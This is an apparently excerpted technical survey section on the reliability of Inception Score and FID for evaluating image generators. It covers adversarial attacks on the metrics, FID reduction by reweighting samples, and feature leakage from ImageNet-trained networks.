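The two copies of Inception-v3 differ by half a percentage point in accuracy, yet the CIFAR-10 photographs score 11.5% higher with one than with the other. Scores from all three networks span 1.5 points, while those of the seven published generators in Zhou and colleagues' list span only 1.2, so changing the network could affect a score more than replacing the worst generator with the best.

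The score also depends on the code used to compute it. Barratt and Sharma found that the most widely used program for computing IS relied on an unusual version of Inception with 1,008 categories instead of 1,000. The standard method also divides 50,000 images into ten batches and averages their scores. A batch of 5,000 contains about five images per ImageNet category, which is too few for a good estimate of how common each label is.

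Scores for real ImageNet photographs differ much more between papers. Barratt and Sharma's are all below 66, while Yang and colleagues report 232.2 for the validation images. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) reports 250.74. The highest score, 331.9, is for training photographs and comes from *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). Inception was trained on those photographs, so it probably labels them more confidently.

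Barratt and Sharma's low scores are hard to reconcile with their measurement of uncertainty. If labels with an average uncertainty of 1.97 bits covered all 1,000 categories evenly, the score would be $1000/2^{1.97}$, or about 255, which is close to the figures from 2022 and 2026. Barratt and Sharma may have divided the photographs into batches while the files were still sorted by category, so that each batch covered only about 100 categories. That would also explain why the scores varied so much between batches, with a standard deviation of about 8 points.

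An IS of 200 could be three times the score of real photographs in one paper and well below it in another. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same network weights, code, image size and number of images. If a paper also reports the score its own pipeline gives real photographs, readers at least have a point of reference.

### Generating images with a robust classifier

One way to make a classifier harder to fool is to include attacks in its training. In adversarial training, each step first searches for the small change $\delta$ to a training photograph that most increases the classifier's error $\mathcal{L}$. It then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the altered photograph:

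$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

A classifier trained in this way is called robust. Invisible changes have little effect on it, so raising the probability of a category takes visible changes, such as adding stripes to make a zebra.

Santurkar and colleagues used a robust classifier to generate images. For each category, they drew a rough starting image from a normal distribution fitted to that category's photographs. They then took 60 steps along the classifier's gradient toward the category, much as Barratt and Sharma had done with an ordinary classifier. Unlike Barratt and Sharma's images, theirs looked like the intended objects, although the classifier labeled only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly. They scored the images with the standard Inception network and compared them with images from BigGAN, the leading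 GAN at the time.

| ImageNet images | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Real training photographs | 331.9 | not given |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |

The robust classifier's images had a higher IS than BigGAN's, but their FID was almost five times as high. Image size complicates the comparison, since BigGAN's images were 256 pixels wide and the classifier's were 224. BigGAN's IS falls to 166.5 at 128 pixels. But the small difference between 256 and 224 pixels can hardly explain why the two scores rank the two sets of images in opposite order.

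Santurkar and colleagues explain the disagreement by calling their samples "essentially adversarial examples". Their procedure optimizes each image so that their classifier labels it confidently, and Inception then labels it confidently too, despite having a different design. IS rewards that confidence but FID does not, and optimizing for a label does not make the images' overall statistics realistic. So the IS of 259 reflects recognizable objects but does not show that these images were closer to photographs than BigGAN's.

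On CIFAR-10, the same method scored only 7.5 on IS, compared with 9.22 for BigGAN and 11.2 for real photographs. This is probably because CIFAR-10's labels differ from the ImageNet labels that Inception uses. CIFAR-10 has one category for cats and ImageNet has several, so when a CIFAR-10 classifier confidently labels an image as a cat, Inception may split its probability between breeds. A high IS therefore depends on optimizing for categories like Inception's own.

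A robust classifier can also produce real improvements. Ganz and Elad (2021), in *BIGRoC*, used one to make small changes to finished images from other generators. On images from a diffusion model at 128 pixels, an ordinary classifier made the FID worse, from 2.97 to 3.19, while the robust one improved it to 2.53. They also showed people 100 pairs of images, before and after the changes, and asked which looked better. In 83% of the pairs, the altered image got more votes than the original. People chose the altered image in 56% of the 1,038 individual answers, chose the original in 19%, and saw no difference in the rest.

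This is good evidence of a visible gain, though the changes mainly sharpened edges and increased contrast, and a picture that looks better is not always more realistic. The size of the gain in IS is harder to trust. When Ganz and Elad altered images from BigGAN-deep, a version of BigGAN, the FID barely moved while the IS rose by more than half:

| BigGAN-deep images at 128 pixels | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|
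| Original | 145.8 | 6.02 |
| Altered toward the category that the robust classifier found most likely | 176.4 | 5.69 |
| Altered toward the category that the generator was meant to show | 226.2 | 5.71 |

Using the intended category instead of the classifier's guess added 50 points to the IS and left the FID almost unchanged. Some of those points may reflect clearer objects, since a picture altered toward the right category should be easier to label. Determining how many would require human ratings of the BigGAN-deep images or a check in a held-out feature space.

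### The same attacks on FID

Alfarra and colleagues attacked both IS and FID in both directions, giving noise good scores and giving real photographs bad ones.

To get a good FID, Alfarra and colleagues paired each noise image with a real photograph and adjusted the noise for 100 steps to bring its Inception features as close as possible to the photograph's. The finished images still looked like noise, but their FID was 1.05 on ImageNet and 9.94 on CIFAR-10. For comparison, Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 1.68 for real validation photographs, though with a different set-up. In a similar attack on IS, Alfarra and colleagues gave each noise image a random target category and reached an IS of 136.82 at ImageNet size.

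Matching the photographs one by one is a stronger attack than Chen's, which matched only their means and covariances. It would probably also defeat the MIND distance of Berthet and colleagues, or any other formula that uses only Inception's features. If every noise image has nearly the same features as a real photograph, a better formula has little left to detect, and only a different network could expose the noise.

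The researchers also made the scores of real photographs worse by changing each pixel value by at most 0.01, which people cannot see. To lower IS, they repeatedly altered each image to reduce the probability of its most likely label, until the classifier gave no label a high probability. The IS of ImageNet photographs fell from 250.74 to 2.88. To raise FID, they altered each image to move its features as far as possible from their original values. The FID between the altered photographs and the originals rose from 0 to 7,929, compared with about 292 for JiT-L's nonsensical one-step pictures.

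Alfarra and colleagues then replaced Inception with robust versions of it and called the resulting distance R-FID. The table shows how much the attack could raise this distance for ImageNet photographs. At the higher setting, the network's adversarial training used larger changes to the images.

| Largest change to a pixel value | R-FID, setting 64 | R-FID, setting 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
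| 0.02 | 293.8 | 92.1 |
| 0.03 | 657.9 | 264.6 |

R-FID, which uses the more robust network, has a different scale from FID. StyleGAN2's portraits have an FID of about 2.65 from real faces but an R-FID of 113.8. A rise to an R-FID of 4.5 is small by comparison, so the more robust network largely defeats the weakest attack. But changes of 0.03 still move photographs to an R-FID of 264.6, more than twice StyleGAN2's score.

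R-FID is also little closer than FID to visual judgement of single images. StyleGAN2's truncation setting makes its faces cleaner but less varied. Alfarra and colleagues criticize FID because it worsened from 2.65 to 21.81 under strong truncation, but R-FID also worsened, from 113.8 to 119.9. Some of both increases is fair, because the truncated faces have lost variety. The researchers say that such measures compare distributions of features, and that capturing visual quality is only a hoped-for side effect.

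### Relevance to published scores

These attacks are not evidence that published scores were faked, or that ordinary generators produce images with similar hidden patterns. No researcher submits altered noise to a benchmark, and anyone who looked at the images would reject them. The attacks also use the classifier's gradient at every step, which ordinary training of a GAN or diffusion model does not.

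They do show that the maximum of IS lies far from real images. Real ImageNet photographs score no more than 332 in any of the pipelines above, while altered noise scores 986. In 2016, Salimans and colleagues collected human judgements of images from generators that scored below real photographs, and for those generators a higher score usually meant better pictures. Those judgements don't cover scores above those of real photographs. Barratt and Sharma add that choosing models by their IS moves them in the same direction as optimizing it, but more slowly.

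A generator can also outscore real data without any adversarial pattern. In the one-dimensional example, a generator that produces only −3 and 3 scores 1.65, while the real data scores 1.22. Neither −3 nor 3 is unusual, since about 8% of the real numbers lie further from zero. The generator scores higher only because it leaves out every number whose class is uncertain.

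## Lowering FID by choosing which generated images to count

FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, so keeping some generated images and discarding others can improve a generator's score without changing the images or the generator's weights. In 2022 Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested how far this selection could lower FID. They cut a portrait generator's FID by two-thirds, with no clear improvement in the portraits. They use the term "perceptual null space" for changes that affect FID without perceptibly changing the results. They found these changes by studying the connection between Inception's features and the ImageNet categories.

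### From features to ImageNet classes

The step from Inception's features $f$ to its logits $z$ is affine, which means that it multiplies by a fixed table $A$ and adds a fixed list $b$:

$$z=Af+b$$

The same step converts the mean and covariance of the features into those of the logits:

$$\mu_z=A\mu+b,\qquad \Sigma_z=A\Sigma A^{\top}$$

If two sets of images have an FID of zero, their logits therefore also have the same means and covariances. A portrait generator can reach a perfect FID only if its images get the same average logits as real portraits for classes such as "bow tie", "oboe" and "washbasin".

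A thousand logits cannot determine 2,048 features, so at least 1,048 independent directions in the feature space have no effect on any logit. Those directions could record something more useful about a face, but in practice they seem to add little. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed a version of FID from the logits for StyleGAN2 at many points in its training. This version correlated almost perfectly with ordinary FID. They call this only a guiding experiment, since other generators might behave differently.

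*Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. The two with the most similar Inception features show different people. The classifier labels both of them "microphone" and the third photograph "groom".

### What FID responds to in a portrait

FID is computed from a whole set of images, so it is hard to tell which parts of a single image affect it. To find out, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more, and measured how FID would change with small changes to that last image. They adapted Grad-CAM, a standard method for showing which regions of an image a classifier's output depends on.

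Write $a^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of its 8-by-8 grid, before Inception averages the grid into one number. The importance of feature $k$ is the average squared effect of those values on FID:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FID}}{\partial a^k_{ij}}\right)^2$$

Because each grid is averaged, a change has the same effect on FID wherever in the grid it occurs. The information about location comes from the last step, which multiplies each of the 2,048 grids by its importance $\alpha_k$ and adds them up. The sum is large wherever the features that matter for FID are strongly active. Enlarging it to the size of the picture gives a heatmap.

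On portraits from StyleGAN2, trained on the FFHQ collection of faces, the brightest regions were mostly outside the face. They coincided with the object named by the classifier's most likely label, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a graduation cap, although the calculation did not use the labels. Averaged over 50,000 portraits, FID was also more sensitive to the surroundings than to the face. ImageNet has no category for people, so Inception's features respond to whatever else is in the frame. The researchers call these incidental responses fringe features.

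ImageNet has several categories for cats, and in pictures of cats the heatmaps covered the subject much better, though some still highlighted objects in the background. The relevance of FID therefore depends on how well the subject fits ImageNet's categories.

To check the maps, the team split each image's pixels into an important half and an unimportant half and added random noise to one or the other. Noise in the important half raised FID more.

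### Matching the most likely label

If FID depends so much on fringe features, matching how often they occur should lower it. The simplest way is to match the Top-1 labels, meaning the single most likely category for each image. Suppose that Inception labels 100 of 1,000 real portraits "bow tie" and 60 "seat belt", and that a generator produces too few bow ties and too many seat belts. Someone can keep generating portraits, file each one under its label, and discard any whose quota is already full:

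| Top-1 label | Real portraits | Generated | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bow tie" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| "Seat belt" | 60 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Anything else | 840 | 1,700 | 840 | 860 |

To see the effect on the distance, imagine a feature that equals 1 for a portrait with a bow tie and 0 for any other. If a share $p$ of the portraits have one, the feature's mean is $p$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Before the selection, the share is 0.10 among the real portraits and 0.05 among the generated ones, so this feature's Fréchet distance is

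$$(0.10-0.05)^2+(0.300-0.218)^2\approx 0.0092$$

After the selection, the two shares are equal and the distance is zero. For a similar seat-belt feature, the distance falls from 0.0055 to zero. But if a fifth of the generator's portraits have mismatched eyes, about a fifth of the selected ones will too, because the selection doesn't depend on the eyes.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did this with all 1,000 labels, sets of 50,000 images and StyleGAN2 generators trained on five datasets. They used only Inception's labels to select the images, then computed the Fréchet distance with SwAV, CLIP and ResNet-50 (another ImageNet classifier) as controls.

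| Dataset | FID before | FID after | FID change | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces | 5.30 | 4.70 | −11.3% | −8.5% | −0.7% | −0.7% |
| LSUN cats | 8.25 | 7.37 | −10.7% | −8.4% | −1.0% | −1.2% |
| LSUN cars | 5.65 | 5.17 | −8.5% | −3.2% | −0.4% | −0.3% |
| LSUN places | 12.96 | 11.76 | −9.3% | −10.5% | −3.2% | −1.1% |
| AFHQ dogs | 10.25 | 9.39 | −8.4% | −3.8% | −0.4% | −2.1% |

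A fall of about 10% is well beyond chance. When *The FID Lottery* (2026) retrained the same kind of ImageNet generator with different random seeds, FID's standard deviation was only 1–2% of its value. But people might not notice a real improvement of 10%, so the researchers looked for a way to make the fall much larger.

### Weighting 250,000 candidates

Their stronger method starts with 250,000 generated images, five times as many as FID needs. Each image $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ that cannot be negative, and the generated set's statistics become weighted ones:

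$$\mu_g(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \Sigma_g(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i-\mu_g(w))(f_i-\mu_g(w))^{\top}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

An optimizer puts these into the FID formula and adjusts all 250,000 weights, step by step, to make the result as small as possible. This takes around 100,000 steps, or about 48 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers then treat the weights as probabilities and draw 50,000 images, so that an image with a large weight can appear several times and one with a tiny weight will probably not appear at all. The generator and the pixels stay as they were. (For dogs, where there were fewer than 5,000 real photographs, they used 25,000 candidates.)

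| Dataset | FID before | FID after | FID change | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% | −37.0% | −12.7% | −4.3% |
| LSUN cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63.0% | −41.8% | −9.4% | −10.7% |
| LSUN cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −62.7% | −33.1% | −10.0% | −5.4% |
| LSUN places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72.3% | −38.5% | −16.7% | −11.1% |
| AFHQ dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42.2% | −17.1% | −5.8% | −4.9% |

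The researchers say that a real 60% improvement would be a major breakthrough and should be obvious to anyone who looked at the pictures.

Running the optimization on the logits instead of the features still lowered FID on faces by 58.1%. Most of the available reduction therefore came from information the classifier uses to assign labels.

Replacing the Fréchet formula did not prevent this gaming either. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) applies maximum mean discrepancy, the method behind CMMD, to Inception's features. Although the optimizer never used KID, the selected portraits had a KID 87.5% lower than randomly chosen ones, and the selected places had one 95.8% lower. On faces, KID also fell by 88.1% when computed with a kernel sensitive to every difference between two distributions, not just differences in the first few moments.

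### Why a few labels are enough

The weighting method matches all the features at once, which makes it hard to tell what FID depends on most. To find out, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced each image's features with a list of 1,000 zeros and ones, with ones for the $N$ categories to which Inception assigns the highest probabilities. They optimized the weights to match the means and covariances of these lists, then measured ordinary FID.

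With $N=1$ this is nearly the same as matching the Top-1 labels. With larger $N$ it also matches how often labels occur together, because the covariance of two such entries is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)=P(a\text{ and }b)-P(a)\,P(b)$$

If "suit" and "bow tie" are both among the top labels in 8% of real portraits, the weighted set has to come close to that share. The lists don't include probabilities, where an object is, or how well it is drawn.

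FID on faces fell steeply over the first few values of $N$ and levelled off slightly above 1.78, the FID reached by optimizing on the full features. The CLIP-based distance hardly changed. As a control, the team marked $N$ categories from the middle of each image's ranking instead of the top, which lowered FID much less. A portrait strongly activates only a handful of ImageNet categories, and these account for most of what FID measures. The other four datasets showed the same pattern.

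### Whether the images got better

The controls are consistent with inflation, but a researcher who had checked only the ResNet-50 distance, which fell by 37% on faces, would have concluded that the gain was largely real. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues attribute that fall to ResNet-50 having learned the same 1,000 labels from the same photographs as Inception, which makes it very sensitive to seat belts and bow ties too. The distance fell by about a third as much with SwAV, which was trained on the same photographs but without the labels. With CLIP, which shares neither, the distance fell least on faces, although on cats it fell slightly more than with SwAV.

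In another comparison, the researchers found that CLIP's distance differed by around 40% between two face generators of visibly different quality. The fall of only 4.3% here is therefore unlikely to mean that CLIP is insensitive to image quality in general.

It is still not zero, and it reached about 11% on cats and places. Some of that may be a real improvement. A set of portraits with the right proportion of graduation caps matches the real collection slightly better, even if no single portrait looks better. The researchers accept that the results may have improved "in some minor way" and conclude that the vast majority of the fall in FID occurred in the perceptual null space.

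They also checked whether the optimizer had simply removed bad pictures. Realistic portraits and visibly flawed ones were about equally common among the images with the smallest 10% of weights and those with the largest 10%. They inspected the images themselves and did not run a study with human raters. That is probably enough to detect an improvement as large as the claimed two-thirds, but it could have missed a small one.

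Veeramacheneni and colleagues later repeated the experiment on StyleGAN2's faces with two different controls. FID fell by 52.5%, from 4.28 to 2.03, while the distance in DINOv2's feature space fell by only 1.5%.

Their other control was their own measure, the Fréchet Wavelet Distance (FWD), which uses no trained network. It splits each image into coarse and fine patterns by taking averages and differences of neighbouring pixels, repeats this on the results until there are 256 groups of numbers, and averages the Fréchet distances of the groups. FWD rose by 17.8%, so the selected set was worse than a random one by this measure. This may be partly because the same favoured images were drawn several times, which made the set less varied.

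### The same test with other networks

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs*, asked which networks are vulnerable to label matching. (They are a different team from the developers of FDr6.) They took a newer StyleGAN model trained on faces, matched its output to the real photographs by Inception's Top-1 labels, and computed the Fréchet distance with a dozen networks. These are some of the results, each an average of three tests:

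| Network | Training | Random images | Matched images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Labels | 2.81 | 2.65 | −5.7% |
| ConvNeXt | Labels | 78.03 | 78.19 | +0.2% |
| RepVGG | Labels | 129.61 | 129.67 | 0.0% |
| CLIP, convolutional version | Captions | 10.34 | 10.36 | +0.2% |
| SwAV | No labels | 0.13 | 0.13 | none visible |

The distances also fell with two label-trained networks of other designs, ResMLP (−3.8%) and Swin, a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to one another. KID computed with Inception fell by 9%, so the change of formula again made no difference to Inception's weakness.

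These results support the main finding of 2022 but complicate its explanation, because the distances measured with ConvNeXt and RepVGG stayed the same even though both networks are also classifiers. A network trained on ImageNet's labels is therefore suspect as a control, but it does not necessarily share Inception's weakness. Only a test like this one can show whether a particular network does.

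Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used heatmaps in 2022 to find a real weakness in Inception, but a narrow heatmap does not by itself show that another network has the same weakness. Heatmaps therefore cannot replace the matching test. Yang and colleagues made similar heatmaps and found that convolutional networks in general respond to small objects such as hats, microphones and sunglasses. Yet matching did not affect SwAV, RepVGG or the convolutional version of CLIP, which are all in that group. It did affect Swin and ResMLP, which respond to wider areas of the image.

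Yang and colleagues treat any fall in the distance as proof that a network is unreliable, since the generator has not changed. This is a little too strict, because a good selection can improve a set of images. In their ImageNet test, the distance fell by 3.6% with Inception and by 1.2% with RepVGG, although they describe RepVGG as robust. The ImageNet figures deserve less weight than those for faces, because the published ConvNeXt and SwAV distances are almost identical for the two datasets, which may be a copying error.

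### When class shares decide a ranking

One generator can get a better FID than another because it happens to reproduce the fringe features better. This is a more practical danger than deliberate weighting, since nobody publishes portraits weighted to minimize FID. Veeramacheneni and colleagues describe such a case on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. They compared Projected FastGAN, which trains with the help of an ImageNet classifier, and DDGAN, a hybrid of a GAN and a diffusion model. Projected FastGAN's portraits have more deformities, including floating heads with no body.

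| CelebA-HQ portraits | Projected FastGAN | DDGAN |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 6.36 | 7.64 |
| FD with Inception retrained on faces | 5.60 | 3.15 |
| FD with DINOv2 | 685.9 | 199.8 |
| FWD | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Human error rate (higher is better) | 20.0% | 32.5% |

Only standard FID favours Projected FastGAN. The human error rates come from a study in which 50 volunteers saw a real picture beside a generated one and picked the one they thought was real. They gave just over 1,000 answers in total, covering two generators on each of two datasets. If the answers were divided evenly among these four combinations, a gap of 12.5 points is about three times its standard error.

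To explain the reversal, the team counted how often Inception gave each label as its Top-1 prediction. The shares for Projected FastGAN's portraits were close to those for the real photographs, while DDGAN's were far off. For more direct evidence, the researchers retrained the same network design on 40 facial attributes instead of ImageNet's categories, and the ranking reversed. The labels the network had learned, rather than its architecture or the Fréchet formula, determined which generator ranked higher.

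They did not resample DDGAN's portraits to match the real label shares and test whether its FID dropped below 6.36. That would take a fall of 17%. Top-1 matching lowered FID by at most 11% in the 2022 experiments, though the label shares of those generators may all have been closer to the real ones than DDGAN's.

On CelebA-HQ, the diffusion model DDPM has a lower (better) FID than the GAN StyleSwin, at 19.1 compared with 23.3, although StyleSwin does better on DINOv2, on FWD and in the researchers' own inspection. DDPM's label shares are closer to those of the real images. On photographs of churches, where the two generators have similar label shares, StyleSwin has the lower FID, at 3.2 compared with 9.5, and also does better on DINOv2 and FWD.

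Veeramacheneni and colleagues present FWD as free of this bias, and it should be, since it was not trained on categories. But it also has no information about objects. In their test of text-to-image models, it ranked Stable Diffusion 1.5 ahead of version 2.1, although users preferred 2.1.

### Where FID remains dependable

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues do not recommend abandoning FID. They write that a large FID is a quite reliable sign of failed training, and that FID "appears highly dependable when monitoring the convergence of a training run". When tuning a generator's settings or making other minor changes lowers FID, the pictures generally seem to improve too. FID is less reliable for comparing generators that differ enough in design or training for one to reproduce the fringe features better. For those comparisons, they advise confirming any gain with a network that was not trained on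 ImageNet's labels.

This advice fits their experiments, because versions of one generator should have similar fringe features. But it rests partly on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models, rather than on a controlled study, and newer results limit the part about settings. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) changed two common settings of Stable Diffusion 1.5, guidance strength and the number of sampling steps. Increasing either one improved the individual images but made FID worse. Lost variety can explain the result for guidance, but it is a weaker explanation for extra steps, which mainly reduce numerical error.

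Those reversals may come from the reference dataset rather than from fringe features. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) finds that FID's relation to quality depends on the real photographs used as the reference. When these are widely spread in feature space, FID depends more on how much of their variety the generator covers, and can get worse while individual pictures improve.

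### Selection in current evaluations

Some recent work deliberately selects images and presents this as a way to use more computing power. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a diffusion model run without added randomness always turns the same starting noise into the same picture, so they try many starting noises and keep the one with the best result. In one version, they selected by FID itself, keeping the image from each group of candidates that brought the set's statistics closest to ImageNet's. FID improved substantially as the number of candidates grew.

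Given the 2022 experiments, an improvement of this kind is little evidence that the images are better. The procedure selects images by their Inception features and then measures distance in the same features, much as the weighting method did. Ma and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because, they argue, a generator's developers would not normally know the details of the final evaluation. Developers of ImageNet generators usually do know them, because the FID protocol is public.

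The team also selected images with classifiers based on CLIP and DINO, keeping the candidate that best fitted its intended category. This raised IS but reduced variety, and with enough candidates the output collapsed towards a few kinds of picture. They call this "verifier hacking". Using a different network did not prevent the problem, because the classifiers scored each picture separately, so variety did not affect the scores.

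A much milder form of selection, generating exactly 50 images per category, is now routine on ImageNet. The alternative is to draw a category at random for each of the 50,000 images, which gives each category 50 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) scored several leading generators both ways, and every one had a lower FID with balanced categories.

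This gain resembles label matching but is more innocent, because it comes from removing noise. Both methods aim at the same equal shares, but the random one adds noise, which biases FID upward just as a small sample does. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) calculates that the effect is 0.11 points for one generator, LlamaGen, with 50,000 images, and that almost all of it comes from the covariances. The same calculation for real validation photographs gives 0.10, so the advantage has little to do with the quality of a generator.

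Balancing the categories therefore makes the estimate more accurate, and it would be harmless if everyone did it. But not everyone does, and *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) points out that many papers do not explain their protocol in detail. An advantage of 0.11 is only 2% of LlamaGen's FID of 5.3, but more than 6% for a generator that matches the real validation photographs' FID of 1.68. That is larger than many of the differences between leading generators.

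## When training networks share features with the metric

A generator can get a misleadingly good FID even if nobody selects its images or tries to improve the score. Many generators are trained with the help of a second network that has already learned to recognize objects, often from the same labelled ImageNet photographs as Inception. The training signal then favours images that reproduce the features FID measures. This is called feature leakage, and it can improve FID more than it improves the images.

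How much a gain in one network's feature space carries over to FID depends on how much that network has in common with Inception, the network FID uses. When Yang and colleagues trained the generator pMF-B to lower its Fréchet distance in ConvNeXt's feature space, its FID fell from 3.31 to 1.64. When they used DINOv2's feature space instead, its FID rose to 4.89.

### Discriminators built on ImageNet features

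An ordinary GAN's discriminator starts from random weights, so it has to learn to represent images while it learns to tell real ones from fakes. Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021), in *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, gave it a ready-made representation. They pass every real and generated image through a frozen EfficientNet, a compact ImageNet classifier, and take features from four of its layers. Fixed random filters mix these features so that the discriminators can't rely on only the most prominent ones. Four small discriminators then process the results, one for each layer, and the training objective adds up their results:

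$$\min_G\max_{\{D_l\}}\sum_{l=1}^{4}\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\log D_l(P_l(x))+\mathbb{E}_z\log\big(1-D_l(P_l(G(z)))\big)\Big)$$

$P_l$ stands for the frozen layers and random filters, $D_l$ for a discriminator, $G$ for the generator and $z$ for its input noise. Training updates only the generator and the discriminators.

The researchers prove that, under ideal conditions, the best generator gives these features the same distribution as real images do. To see why this could lower FID, suppose that Inception's features $f$ are a linear function of the training network's features $g$, plus a remainder $e$ that is uncorrelated with $g$:

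$$f=Bg+e,\qquad \mu_f=B\mu_g+\mu_e,\qquad \Sigma_f=B\Sigma_gB^{\top}+\Sigma_e$$

A generator that matches the distribution of $g$ also matches the first part of the mean and covariance. Only the remainder can add to its FID, and the remainder is smaller when the networks have more in common.

A perfect generator would match real images in every other way too, as long as the features keep all the information in the image. Real generators are imperfect, and the errors that remain after training are likely to have little effect on EfficientNet's features. Many of the same errors may also have little effect on Inception's features.

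Sauer and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and did not train with Inception, "to avoid strong correlations with the evaluation metric". But EfficientNet, which they used instead, had learned the same ImageNet categories.

Projected GAN used FastGAN, a small and fast generator, and got the best published FID on 22 benchmark datasets. On bedrooms, its FID was 1.52, compared with 6.15 for the best earlier model with the same training budget. On churches, it beat StyleGAN2's best FID of 3.39 after 1.1 million training images, compared with 88 million for StyleGAN2. Training time fell from five days to less than three hours.

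### The human preference study

Sauer and colleagues also asked 28 people to compare sheets of nine images. The sheets came from Projected GAN, FastGAN, StyleGAN2-ADA (a version of StyleGAN2 designed for limited data) and the real datasets. After seeing real examples, participants chose which sheet in each pair looked more like the real images and which better covered their variety.

Over ten datasets, Projected GAN had 25% of the wins for realism, StyleGAN2-ADA had 15%, FastGAN had 6%, and real images had the rest. On faces, however, StyleGAN2-ADA had 32% of the wins and Projected GAN only 5%, even though Projected GAN's FID was less than half of StyleGAN2-ADA's. StyleGAN2-ADA also led on variety, 24% to 12%. The researchers acknowledge that Projected GAN sometimes makes faces with wrong proportions and other flaws, "even at state-of-the-art FID".

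In the method's defence, they report that several other measures rank the generators in the same order as FID. These include Fréchet distances computed with SwAV and CLIP, and a distance that uses no trained network. But a ranking hides the size of each gain. The table uses their published figures to show how much lower Projected GAN's distances were than StyleGAN2-ADA's on the five larger datasets:

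| Dataset | Difference in FID | Difference in FD with CLIP | Realism wins, Projected GAN | Realism wins, StyleGAN2-ADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple 3D shapes) | −91% | −83% | 42% | 14% |
| Bedrooms | −87% | −72% | 16% | 5% |
| City streets | −59% | −50% | 15% | 17% |
| Faces | −58% | −27% | 5% | 32% |
| Churches | −73% | −14% | 9% | 16% |

On CLEVR and bedrooms, where people clearly preferred Projected GAN, its advantage with CLIP was nearly as large as its advantage in FID. The CLIP advantage was less than half the FID advantage on faces and less than a fifth on churches, and people preferred StyleGAN2-ADA on both. This suggests that much of the FID gain was real on some datasets and inflated on others. The evidence is strongest for faces, because with 28 people and three comparisons per dataset, the smaller gaps in preference for churches and city streets could be due to chance.

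### Two face generators with the same FID

To look more closely at faces, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained Projected FastGAN and StyleGAN2 on FFHQ and compared them at roughly equal FID. The two also had similar recall, an estimate of how much of the real images' variety a generator covers. If FID were reliable here, the generated faces should have looked about equally good.

Unselected samples from Projected FastGAN contained many more distorted faces than those from StyleGAN2. The Fréchet distance in CLIP's feature space was also around 40% lower (better) for StyleGAN2. The researchers conclude that Projected FastGAN's FID was better than it should have been, and that at least some of its apparent improvement lay in the perceptual null space. They think information leaked from the pretrained network, so the generator reproduced the ImageNet-like aspects of the photographs more closely.

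The mismatch between FID and quality is well supported, since the earlier preference study also found it. The evidence for the cause is less direct because the two generators also differ in design. A cleaner experiment would train the same generator twice, changing only whether the discriminator's features came from ImageNet labels. Recall is an imperfect control because it also relies on an ImageNet classifier.

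Later work on celebrity portraits supports the explanation, since Projected FastGAN lost its lead there when Veeramacheneni and colleagues retrained Inception on facial attributes.

Leakage may also help explain why StyleGAN-XL had a good FID in the study by Stein and colleagues but fooled people least often. Its discriminator also uses features from ImageNet-trained networks, so FID may have overstated the quality of this GAN's images as well as understated that of diffusion models' images.

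### Perceptual losses

Leakage can also come from a perceptual loss, which measures the difference between two images by comparing their features in a pretrained network. A common choice is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which usually uses an ImageNet classifier called VGG:

$$d(x,y)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{i,j}\big\|w_l\odot\big(\hat\phi^{\,l}_{ij}(x)-\hat\phi^{\,l}_{ij}(y)\big)\big\|^2$$

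Here $\hat\phi^{\,l}_{ij}$ is the feature vector at row $i$ and column $j$ of layer $l$, scaled to unit length. The layer has $H_l$ rows and $W_l$ columns, and the weights $w_l$ set how much each feature counts. Unlike FID, LPIPS compares two images at a time and depends on where each feature occurs.

Consistency models, which can generate an image in one step, originally relied on LPIPS. In training, the model receives two versions of a photograph with slightly different amounts of noise, and the loss measures how far apart its two outputs are. Song and Dhariwal (2023), in *Improved Techniques for Training Consistency Models*, warn that LPIPS could bias the evaluation, because LPIPS and Inception both learned from ImageNet. It also adds computation. They replaced it with the Pseudo-Huber distance, which uses only the pixel values:

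$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\|x-y\|^2+c^2}-c$$

For small differences this behaves like a squared distance, but it gives large differences less weight than a squared distance would. The constant $c$ sets where the change occurs.

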